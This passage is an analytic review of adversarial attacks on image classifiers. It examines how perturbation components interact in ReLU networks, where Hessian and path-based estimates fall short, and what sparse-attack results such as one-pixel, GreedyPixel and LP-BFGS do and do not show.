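Their accuracy figures are more informative. One of their attacks picks the most promising wrong class and follows the gradient of the difference between its logit and the true class's. If no unit switched within the cap of 0.2, these logit differences would be linear and a single step would be the best possible attack. A single step left the network with 28.4% accuracy, but taking steps of 0.05 and recomputing the gradient after each one left only 7.4%. The 21-percentage-point gap must come from units that switched along the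 way.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also prove that when the number of inputs is large, a small enough step switches hardly any units. The proof assumes that each unit's bias is far larger than a typical image's contribution to the unit's input. Such units would rarely switch between any two images, so the theorem is weak evidence about trained networks.

They split the change in the network's output into a linear term, which uses the weights that apply at the attacked image, and a term for the units that switched on or off. These terms do not correspond to single effects and interactions. For max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 1) with d₁ = d₂ = 1, the linear term is 2 and the switching term is −1, but the single effects are zero and the interaction is +1.

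Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) point out in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* that small changes to many pixels are a natural way to reach a distant kink. They studied networks in which every on-off gate depends linearly on the image, so the distance to each gate's switching point is easy to compute. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, multi-step attacks (capped at 0.3) flipped gates on fewer images after adversarial training, and many gates had switching points farther from the images.

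Deeper layers may be affected more. In a ResNet-18, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that multi-step attacks activated 1.1 to 1.4 times as many features as clean images in most layers, and 2.8 times as many in the last group of layers. The features come from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to describe a layer's activity with a few patterns at a time, so the figures are not counts of switched ReLU units.

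The errors of the quadratic fit also show signs of kinks. For a smooth function, the error grows with the cube of the distance, so doubling a small distance should raise the mean squared error 64-fold. In Torop and colleagues' MNIST network, doubling the distance raised it only about eightfold, as one would expect if the number of switched units grows in proportion to distance and each adds a small error of random sign.

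Tests along a straight line can miss interactions, however. The unit max(0, d₁ − d₂ − 0.5) stays off all the way from the clean image to the full perturbation because the two components offset each other. The first component alone switches it on, so the interaction is −0.5 even though the unit's output has no kink along the line. Conversely, max(0, d₁ − 0.5) has a kink along the line but no interaction, since only one component affects it. Counting regions along the line therefore can't replace measuring the effects of subsets of the perturbation.

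### Effects of three or more components

The Hessian describes interactions between pairs of components, so it can miss interactions among three or more. Suppose the utility is d₁d₂d₃ and each component goes from 0 to 1. No single component or pair has any effect, but all three together raise the utility by 1. The second derivative with respect to d₁ and d₂ is d₃, which is zero at the clean image. The gradient and the entire Hessian are zero there, although the interaction share is 100%.

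An analyst can still detect this effect by measuring a pair interaction in the right context. The interaction between components 1 and 2 is 0 when component 3 is absent and 1 when it is present. The Hessian at the clean image corresponds only to the case where component 3 is absent.

ReLU units can produce effects that need far more than three components. Suppose a unit's input is −0.5 at the clean image, and perturbing each of 100 pixels raises it by 0.01. Perturbing any 50 or fewer of these pixels has no effect on the unit's output, but perturbing all 100 raises it to 0.5. This joint effect consists entirely of interactions. Any two pixels interact only if exactly 49 of the others are already perturbed, and then only by 0.01. An analyst who tested every pair on the clean image, or with all the other pixels perturbed, would find no interaction.

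In a real network, inputs push each unit by unequal amounts and units have different thresholds, so the interactions are spread over more contexts. The example still matters for perturbations of many pixels, because each pixel's push is small and a unit may need dozens of them to switch. Zhang and colleagues claim to prove that most of an attack's utility comes from interactions in the presence of many other components. If so, the Hessian at the clean image describes interactions in the contexts that matter least.

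### Cost and noise

The input Hessian for a CIFAR-10 image has 9,437,184 entries, according to *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022). Torop and colleagues put the number at around ten billion for an ImageNet photograph.

Cheng and colleagues detect attacked images by summing the absolute values of the Hessian's entries. This sum does not distinguish components that reinforce each other from components that interfere. They also replace the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which takes less computation because it keeps only the softmax term. The sums for the two matrices were strongly correlated over 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. However, their VGG16 is a ReLU network, so the two matrices are identical except where a ReLU's input is zero. The correlation is therefore not evidence that the network adds little nonlinearity of its own.

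An analyst can estimate δᵀHδ without computing the full Hessian, by comparing two gradients a short distance apart along δ. Averaging the same quantity over perturbations whose components have independently and randomly flipped signs leaves only the diagonal terms, which can then be subtracted to get the total predicted interaction. But measuring the effect of each component of a CIFAR-10 perturbation directly takes only 3,074 evaluations of the network and involves no approximation, so there is little reason to use a Hessian to calculate the interaction share.

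### Smoothing the network

A common way to handle kinks is to replace each ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. The Hessian then exists everywhere, but it is the Hessian of the smoothed network rather than the original.

The function max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 1) has an interaction of 1. If a softplus replaces the ReLU, the Hessian at the clean image predicts an interaction of 0.20 at β = 1 and 0.0005 at β = 10, and no value of β gives a prediction above 0.23. The softened function's true interaction is 0.24 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 10. The Hessian therefore reflects the kink only when β is low enough to change the function substantially.

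Torop and colleagues' Gaussian smoothing does not change the network, but the resulting Hessian describes average behaviour around the image. In one experiment, they trained a ReLU network to reproduce K·x₁·x₂, where K is 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, the smoothed Hessian gave an interaction of about 2.5, the average of the four values of K, at nearly every noise level. Softplus gave this value only within a narrow range of β. The average is a fair description of the surroundings, but an attack moves the input into one quadrant, where the interaction may be 12 or −10.

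The mismatch can be greater with more inputs. Random noise of the same length as a CIFAR-10 perturbation typically moves the image along the attack direction by only about 1/55 of that length, so it will rarely trigger a unit that switches only near the end of an attack. Torop and colleagues recognised that attacks depend on extreme rather than average behaviour, so they chose the noise level for their attacks by testing different levels on separate images.

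Gaussian smoothing predicted the network's outputs better than softplus in all 18 comparisons, although these covered only three noise levels for Gaussian smoothing and more than 100 values of β for softplus. In attacks of length 0.4 on CIFAR-10, adding the Hessian under softplus reduced the share of images that kept their class from 29.5% to 23.5%. This was a larger improvement than with Gaussian smoothing, but the Gaussian-smoothed gradient alone reduced the share to 17%. Much of the Hessian's apparent benefit under softplus may therefore have come from compensating for a poorer gradient.

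Gaussian smoothing also introduces sampling error. The number of samples needed for Torop and colleagues' guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs and to the inverse square of the permitted error. If the noise is as long as a CIFAR-10 perturbation, one sample estimates the second-order term with an error of about 28 times the first-order gain, and reducing the error to 10% of the gain would take about 77,000 gradients. Pairing each noisy image with one whose noise has the opposite sign cancels the part of the error that comes from a constant gradient.

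### Integrating along a path

Path methods follow the function over the whole perturbation instead of extrapolating from one end. Integrated gradients, the best-known example, assigns component i the amount

δᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂v(x + tδ)/∂xᵢ dt,

where v is the utility and t runs from the clean image to the attacked one. These amounts add up to the joint effect, however large the perturbation is and however many kinks it crosses.

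However, the amount assigned to each component combines its single effect with a share of its interactions. In both kink examples, each component receives one half, although the interaction is +1 in one example and −1 in the other. An analyst must still measure the single effects to tell the examples apart.

Approximating the integral can also introduce errors. The usual rule is to take enough gradients for the amounts to add up to the correct total, but the individual amounts can still be wrong. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* found that amounts calculated this way were off by 24% to 45% on average on three CIFAR-10 networks.

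Integrated Hessians extends the idea to pairs by integrating second derivatives along the path. This integral would miss every kink in a ReLU network's logits, so the method replaces the ReLUs with softplus. Its scores still differ from the interactions measured by switching components on and off. In the softened version of max(0, d₁ + d₂ − 1), all four Hessian entries are equal at every point. The integral therefore assigns as much curvature to the individual components as to the pair, even though neither component has an effect alone in the ReLU version. With many equal components, the diagonal becomes a small part of the total, but the path still misses units like max(0, d₁ − d₂ − 0.5), which switch on only when part of the perturbation is present.

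### Sets of interacting pixels

*H-Sets*, from the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, uses the Hessian to find groups of pixels that work together. The method has four steps.

1. A segmentation model divides the image into objects and parts.
2. In each segment, integrated gradients picks the most important pixel as a starting point.
3. The method calculates that pixel's row of the Hessian, adds the pixels whose entries exceed a threshold, and repeats the process from those pixels until the set reaches a size limit.
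4. It scores the set by integrating gradients along a path from a black image to the real one.

Calculating only a few rows avoids computing the full matrix, but it still took 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, depending on the network, while integrated gradients took at most a quarter of a second. The method also replaces the ReLU with a smooth curve, chosen because it gave less noisy explanations than softplus.

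A set of components built from pairwise interactions may have no joint effect beyond those of its pairs. In d₁d₂ + d₂d₃, the second component interacts with each of the others, so the procedure could group all three, although the function has no three-way effect. The function d₁d₂d₃ does have a three-way effect, but its Hessian is zero at the origin, so the procedure would find nothing.

The scores are also unsuited to measuring an interaction share. They add up absolute values, so they cannot be negative even when pixels interfere, and they include the pixels' separate effects. They also describe input pixels rather than perturbation components, because the path starts from a black image. In a test on digits with an artificial patch that gave away the class, the method did identify the patch as important. This is evidence that it can locate what a classifier relies on, which is its purpose.

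### Conclusions that survive

For a smooth function, the interaction of two components on the clean image equals δᵢδⱼ times the average of the Hessian entry Hᵢⱼ over the images reached by applying any fraction of each change. If Hᵢⱼ keeps its sign over that small range, the second-order estimate, δᵢδⱼHᵢⱼ at the clean image, has the correct sign. If Hᵢⱼ is also nearly constant, the estimate is about the right size.

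In the 40-component example, the Hessian predicts an interaction of 0.00071 for each pair. The true value on the clean image is 0.00086, so the prediction has the correct sign but is 18% too low. If 19 other components are already on, however, the same pair has an interaction of 0.0100, 14 times the prediction. The total interaction in the attack averages 0.0049 per pair over the 780 pairs.

A Hessian can therefore support claims about which components reinforce or oppose each other when the perturbation is small and the function is smooth. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of one-step and many-step attacks, which assumes a quadratic loss, is most reliable under these conditions. The interaction share of a full attack depends on how each component acts when hundreds or thousands of others are already present, so it has to be measured on perturbed images.

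## How attack success grows with the number of pixels

Papers on sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels, usually report how often an attack succeeds rather than how its components interact. Success rates rise with the number of pixels, but they would rise with or without interactions, so comparing different ways of choosing the pixels is more informative.

### From one pixel to a few dozen

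Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, searched for single-pixel changes that alter a classifier's answer. Their method starts with 400 random candidates, each a position and a colour. It combines them into 400 new ones, keeps the better of each old and new pair, and repeats this up to 100 times. It needs only the network's class probabilities. They also tried changing three and five pixels.

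| Pixels changed | Success at reaching a chosen wrong class | Success at reaching any wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.8% | 68.7% |
| 3 | 40.6% | 86.5% |
| 5 | 44.0% | 86.3% |

The first two rows are for an all-convolutional network. According to the paper's text, the five-pixel run used the same network, but a caption lists a different one, so the last row may not be comparable to the first two.

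The one-pixel figure of 68.7% is also high because of the images used. They came from a version of CIFAR-10 on the competition site Kaggle that includes blurred and noisy copies, and Su and colleagues kept images that the network already got wrong, treating its prediction as the true label. One-pixel attacks succeeded on 22.6% to 35.2% of correctly classified images from the original test set, depending on the network. On ImageNet, they fooled AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on 16.0% of 150 images.

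The linear explanation attributes vulnerability to the accumulation of many small changes. Su and colleagues suggest that this accumulation may not be necessary to explain vulnerability. That is true when the changes are large, as theirs were. Their attacks moved the chosen pixel's colour values by an average of 123 to 158 brightness steps out of 255, depending on the network, which is at least 15 times as far as a cap of 8/255 allows. A one-pixel attack therefore provides little evidence about how thousands of small changes combine, and it involves no interactions between pixels.

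Newer attacks succeed on nearly every image by changing a few dozen pixels. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares its attack with BruSLe, which uses Bayesian optimisation to search for sparse perturbations. GreedyPixel evaluates the network eight times for each pixel it visits, so the average number of evaluations gives an upper limit on the average number of pixels changed. The local search in the table is an older attack whose results Su and colleagues quote.

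| Dataset and network | Attack | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | One-pixel | 1 | 35.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | Local search | 33 | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | BruSLe | 10 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | GreedyPixel | at most 40 on average | 100% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | One-pixel | 1 | 16.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | BruSLe | 50 | 98.0% |
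| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | GreedyPixel | at most 123 on average | 99.9% |

BruSLe and GreedyPixel had no cap on the change to each pixel in these runs. With a cap of 4/255, GreedyPixel needed many more pixels. Without access to ResNet-50's gradients, it fooled the network on 60.0% of ImageNet images after visiting up to 2,500 pixels, 89.2% after up to 6,250, and 98.1% after up to 12,500, which is a quarter of the image.

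The *σ-zero* attack looks for the fewest colour values that must be changed to make a network misclassify each image. It adjusts all the values together by gradient descent and, after each step, resets any change below a threshold to zero. The threshold rises while the image is misclassified and falls otherwise. The *σ-zero* paper reports higher success rates and fewer changed values than competing sparse attacks in tests on 18 networks. Finding the minimum is computationally intractable in general, so the numbers from any such attack are upper limits on it. They are also not directly comparable with pixel counts, because they are counts of colour values.

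### Why success rises with or without interactions

Every one-pixel attack is also an allowed five-pixel attack, because the attacker can leave the other four pixels alone. So with a perfect search, the success rate can never fall as the pixel limit rises. A decrease, such as the small one between three and five pixels in the results of Su and colleagues, must come from an imperfect search or a difference between the experiments.

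Letting the attacker change more pixels also gives them many more sets of pixels to choose from. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, which form about 178 million sets of three and 9.3 trillion sets of five. Suppose a randomly chosen set has a one-in-a-billion chance of fooling the network, whatever its size. An attacker limited to one pixel would almost certainly find none that works, but an attacker allowed five would have about 9,300 working sets.

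Success can rise suddenly even if the pixels don't interact and their effects simply add up. Suppose each changed pixel adds exactly 1 to the margin, and the clean margins of the images are spread evenly between −5 and −3. Changing three pixels fools none of the images, changing four fools half of them, and changing five fools all of them.

The number of changed pixels also doesn't measure the size of a perturbation well. Su and colleagues list a fast gradient sign attack on Network in Network that changes all 1,024 pixels and succeeds on 93.7% of images, which is a lower rate than that of the 33-pixel local search. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel slightly, while sparse attacks can change a few pixels by a large amount.

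The success rate of a five-pixel attack measures only whether the pixels' joint effect crossed the threshold. Measuring the share of that effect due to interactions would take only seven evaluations of the network per image.

### Ranking pixels and choosing them together

Comparing methods of selecting pixels can provide indirect evidence of interactions. Suppose each pixel has one fixed change that the attacker can apply or leave out. If the effects of these changes on the margin add up exactly, the best set of k pixels consists of the k pixels with the largest single effects. A search over whole sets can therefore do better than ranking pixels by their single effects only if the changes interact, provided that both methods use the same changes and the ranking uses measured effects.

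A joint search can improve on the ranking whether interactions are negative or positive, so the improvement does not show their sign. Suppose pixels A and B each raise the margin by 3, and pixel C raises it by 2. If A and B are redundant, they raise it by only 3 together. The ranking picks A and B, but the joint search picks A and C, which raise the margin by 5 if they don't interact. The joint search gains 2 because it avoids a negative interaction. It could also gain by finding two pixels that have no effect alone but a large effect together.

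A stricter test for positive interactions compares the effect of changing a set of k pixels together with the sum of the k largest single-pixel effects. If the set raises the margin by more than that sum, at least one pair in it must have a positive interaction in some context. GreedyPixel considers eight possible changes per pixel, so measuring every single-pixel effect on a CIFAR-10 image would take 8,192 evaluations. If the ranking used each pixel's best change, the sum of the top k effects would be the most that any k-pixel attack using these changes could raise the margin if effects were additive.

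Equal performance is not evidence that interactions are absent. With two classes, the loss increases with the margin, so when the margin is additive, the same set of k pixels is best for both. The loss can still have an interaction share of 96%, as in the 40-component example. The ranking test therefore avoids one problem with measuring the loss, but it can miss real interactions that preserve the order of the pixels.

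### Attacks on a fixed set of values

In *LP-BFGS Attack*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2022) compared several attacks on the same colour values. They ranked each image's values once by integrated gradients and let the attacks change only the top k.

- The fast gradient sign attack moves every selected value as far as the pixel range allows in one step.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack adjusts the values together over 200 iterations.
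- LP-BFGS also adjusts them together, using successive gradients to approximate the Hessian.

The table gives success rates for a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. It includes the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which chooses its own values and updates its ranking after every step. The figure in brackets is the average number of values this attack changed.

| Values allowed | Fast gradient sign | Carlini-Wagner | LP-BFGS | Saliency map |
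|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.2% | 55.5% | 59.6% | 30.1% (15) |
| 40 | 35.9% | 82.9% | 84.3% | 51.3% (26) |
| 60 | 43.1% | 90.4% | 93.0% | 65.6% (35) |
| 80 | 46.9% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 76.6% (42) |
| 100 | 48.9% | 98.5% | 98.0% | 85.8% (47) |

The joint attacks succeeded about twice as often as the fast gradient sign attack at every limit, and they changed the image much less. With 100 values, the Carlini-Wagner perturbations had an average L1 size of 4.8, compared with 51 for the fast gradient sign attack. The fast gradient sign attack would be the best possible attack on the selected values if the two-class score were linear, so the network is far from linear over the full pixel range.

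This gap could arise even if the values don't interact. Suppose the margin is a sum of separate functions, one for each value, and that moving a value a short way raises the margin but moving it further lowers it. Fast gradient sign would then overshoot, while an iterative attack could stop at the best point. To rule this out, an analyst could find the best change for each value alone, apply these changes together, and compare the result with the joint attack.

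The second-derivative information in LP-BFGS added little. With the same kind of loss, LP-BFGS beat the Carlini-Wagner attack by four percentage points on the residual network with 20 values changed, but had no advantage with 100. On Network in Network, it was seven points behind with 100 values changed. On ImageNet, LP-BFGS had its clearest lead in a version that used a different loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack, cross-entropy instead of a difference of logits.

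The saliency map results are harder to interpret because that attack had to reach a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake. It also moved values by the full range and often changed fewer values than the limit allowed. Its average of 47 changed values at the highest limit is not comparable with a fixed limit of 47, since it could change few values in easy images and up to 100 in hard ones. So the lower success rates are not evidence that updating the ranking is useless.

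Zhang, Qian and colleagues also tested the ranking itself on ImageNet. The table gives success rates for LP-BFGS with cross-entropy on a 34-layer residual network.

| Values changed | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 24.5% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| 400 | 89.3% | 63.8% | 39.4% |
| 1,000 | 97.6% | 94.7% | 69.1% |

With 1,000 values, about 0.5% of the image's total, choosing at random worked almost as well as using the ranking. But success rates near 100% don't show differences in the margin, so the choice of values may still have mattered. The ranking also uses integrated gradients, which estimate how much each existing colour value contributes to the true class relative to a baseline image, rather than single effects, meaning how much changing each value would help the attacker.

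BruSLe reached 98.0% success on ImageNet with 50 pixels, or 150 colour values, while LP-BFGS reached only 89.3% with 400 values ranked by integrated gradients. A joint search for locations may therefore do much better than this ranking, but the comparison is only suggestive because the networks, image sizes and search budgets differ. A joint search could also do better just by finding large single effects that the integrated gradients missed.

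### Updating the ranking during an attack

GreedyPixel ranks pixels by the sum of the absolute gradients of the margin with respect to their three colour values. It then visits them in that order. At each pixel, it tries all eight ways of moving the three colours up or down by the cap and keeps the best one if it raises the margin. Each choice takes account of the pixels GreedyPixel has already changed.

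Wang, Chang and colleagues used CIFAR-10, with a cap of 4/255, to test whether updating the pixel ranking helps an attack that has access to the network's gradients. When they restricted the attack to the top 10% of pixels in the initial ranking, about 102 pixels, it fooled the WideResNet on 50.3% of images. Without this restriction but with a new ranking every 100 steps, it fooled the network on 97.4%.

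Unlike the first run, the second could change far more than 102 pixels, because each new ranking can bring in new ones. A standard measure of similarity between the clean and attacked images was 0.997 for the first run and 0.995 for the second. Attacking a fixed 30% of the pixels also gave 0.995 and succeeded on 90.3% of images. At equal similarity, updating the ranking therefore raises the success rate by about seven percentage points instead of 47, although similarity is only a rough substitute for a pixel count.

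Updating the ranking helped less when it came from an adversarially trained substitute for the attacked network. Success rose from 29.9% with the top 10% of pixels to 40.0% with a new ranking every 100 steps. This may be because adversarially trained networks are closer to linear, so their rankings change less during an attack. The substitute's gradients may also be a poor guide to the attacked network.

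The order in which GreedyPixel visited pixels had a modest effect when it could visit the whole image. When it used gradients from the attacked network to order them, it visited an average of 189 pixels before succeeding on a CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 278 in random order. A difference like this would also arise if the pixels' effects on the score added up and some pixels had larger effects than others.

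A second pass over the same pixels provides better evidence of interactions. If the margin is additive, the best change to a pixel doesn't depend on the others, so the first pass finds the best change for every pixel and a second pass gains nothing. If pixels interact, later changes can alter the best change for an earlier pixel. Wang, Chang and colleagues state that after one full pass no change to a single pixel can improve the attack, but this is guaranteed only if pixels don't interact.

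Some of their own results are inconsistent with an additive margin, under which a second pass could never succeed where the first had failed. One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 evaluations. The attack succeeded on 996 of 1,000 images within 10,000 evaluations and on the other four within 15,000, so those four needed a second pass. In a similar test on 64 by 64 pixel images from ImageNet, three of 1,000 needed more than one pass.

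These seven images are evidence of interactions in the margin, although a switch between leading wrong classes could have caused those interactions even if every logit was linear. The seven are also a small minority, since the attack succeeded on at least 92.6% of the CIFAR-10 images during the first pass. Success in the first pass is compatible with additivity but doesn't establish it, because the attack chose each change based on the earlier ones.

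### Submodularity

A function of sets is submodular if adding an element to a larger set never gains more than adding it to a smaller set inside it. Economists call this diminishing returns. Formally, for any sets A ⊆ B and any element e outside B,

F(A ∪ {e}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {e}) − F(B).

If B is A plus one element, the right side minus the left side is the interaction between that element and e. Submodularity therefore means no pair has a positive interaction in any context. If an attack utility v were submodular, the joint effect of several pixels could never exceed the sum of their individual effects, and a multi-pixel attack would be strong only because those effects add up.

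Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, used approximate submodularity to design an attack that needs only the network's outputs. They noticed that projected gradient descent usually pushes colour values all the way to the cap, so they considered only perturbations that move every value up or down by ε. The set S contains the values that move up, and the function to maximise is

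F(S) = ℓ(x + ε Σ_{i∈S} eᵢ − ε Σ_{i∉S} eᵢ),

where eᵢ is a change of one unit to value i alone. The attack adds values to S while this raises the loss, then removes values while that raises it, and repeats the process. To save computation, it remembers how much each value would have gained earlier. If F is submodular, the gain cannot increase as S grows, so the attack can postpone rechecking values with small earlier gains.

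Moon and colleagues give a counterexample to exact submodularity. Their linear two-class model has two inputs, each with a weight of −1, and the clean image is (0, 0). With ε = 1, the loss is 0.13 when both inputs move down. Moving one input up instead raises the loss by 0.57, and moving the other up as well raises it by another 1.43. The second gain is larger, so F is not submodular.

The score in this example is linear, and each input changes it by exactly 2, so the violation comes entirely from the loss function. The violation also occurs in almost every two-class linear model, because among any three inputs with nonzero weights, at least two have weights of the same sign, and those two have a positive interaction in F.

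Their evidence for approximate submodularity is indirect. They tested 100 random CIFAR-10 images on an adversarially trained wide residual network, with perturbations capped at 8/255. Adding values greedily gave losses comparable to those from projected gradient descent, and removing values as well gave slightly higher losses. Such methods have performance guarantees for submodular functions, so they should do well if F is nearly submodular.

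But a greedy search can work well without submodularity. In a two-class linear model, the search finds the best perturbation because each input has one direction that always raises the loss, yet F is not submodular if at least three inputs have nonzero weights. Adversarially trained networks tend to be closer to linear than ordinary ones, so they suit greedy methods whether or not interactions in the loss are negative.

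The theoretical guarantee is weak for images unless violations of submodularity are extremely small. For a nonnegative submodular F, either the set found by the search or its complement achieves at least a third of the highest possible loss. For other functions, the guarantee subtracts a penalty from the highest possible loss before dividing by three. The penalty is the largest positive pair interaction multiplied by a number that grows with the square of the number of image values. Even if the search finds the best set and half of the 3,072 values move up, that number is about 2.4 million, so an interaction of one millionth would subtract about 2.4 from the highest loss before the division.

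Interactions in F also differ from those between perturbation components, because F switches each value between −ε and +ε instead of between its clean and perturbed states. For a quadratic loss, the interaction in F is 4ε²Hᵢⱼ, while the interaction between components is δᵢHᵢⱼδⱼ. These have the same sign if both values move in the same direction, and opposite signs if one moves up and the other down. So F could be submodular while two components of the finished attack reinforce each other.

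### Why a few pixels can be enough

Some explanations of sparse attacks don't depend on measured interactions. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that geometry naturally produces adversarial examples at a small Hamming distance whenever neural networks divide a high-dimensional input space into a bounded number of labelled regions. The Hamming distance between two images is the number of input values that differ.

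A linear classifier, whose logits contain no interactions between colour values, illustrates why the number of classes can matter more than the number of pixels. With ten classes, nine differences between logits determine the prediction. To make a picture of a cat produce the same nine differences as a picture of a ship, an attacker has to solve nine linear equations. Changing nine of the image's 3,072 colour values is enough if their weights are linearly independent, and nine would still be enough for a larger image.

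The limited range of pixel values complicates this argument. If the solution requires a colour value of 40 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker has to spread the change over more colour values. In a deep network, such large changes would also switch many units on or off, so solving the equations at the clean image would not be enough.

Another argument applies to any classifier. Consider every possible image with N pixels, and give each pixel an independently random colour. For each image, count the fewest pixel changes needed to leave a particular class, with zero for images already outside it. Changing one pixel can alter this count by at most one. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result in probability, then limits how far the count strays from its average:

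P(count ≥ average + t) ≤ exp(−2t²/N).

The same limit applies below the average. Images outside the class have a count of zero, so if they make up a fraction q of all images, the average can be at most √(N ln(1/q)/2). This upper bound and the typical spread both grow in proportion to √N, the width of a square image in pixels.

If a class contains a tenth of all possible 32 by 32 images, changing 67 or fewer pixels, about 6.5% of the image, is enough to move at least 99% of its members out of the class. For 224 by 224 images, the number is 468, or about 0.9%. This number grows in proportion to the width of the image, while the total number of pixels grows with the square of the width.

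We can conclude little about photographs from this bound, because almost all possible images look like noise and photographs are such a tiny fraction of them that every photograph could be an exception. A class that contains nearly all possible images can also be much harder to leave. For the classes it covers, the bound holds whether the effects of changing different pixels add, reinforce each other or interfere, so we cannot tell which of these happens from the existence of few-pixel attacks.
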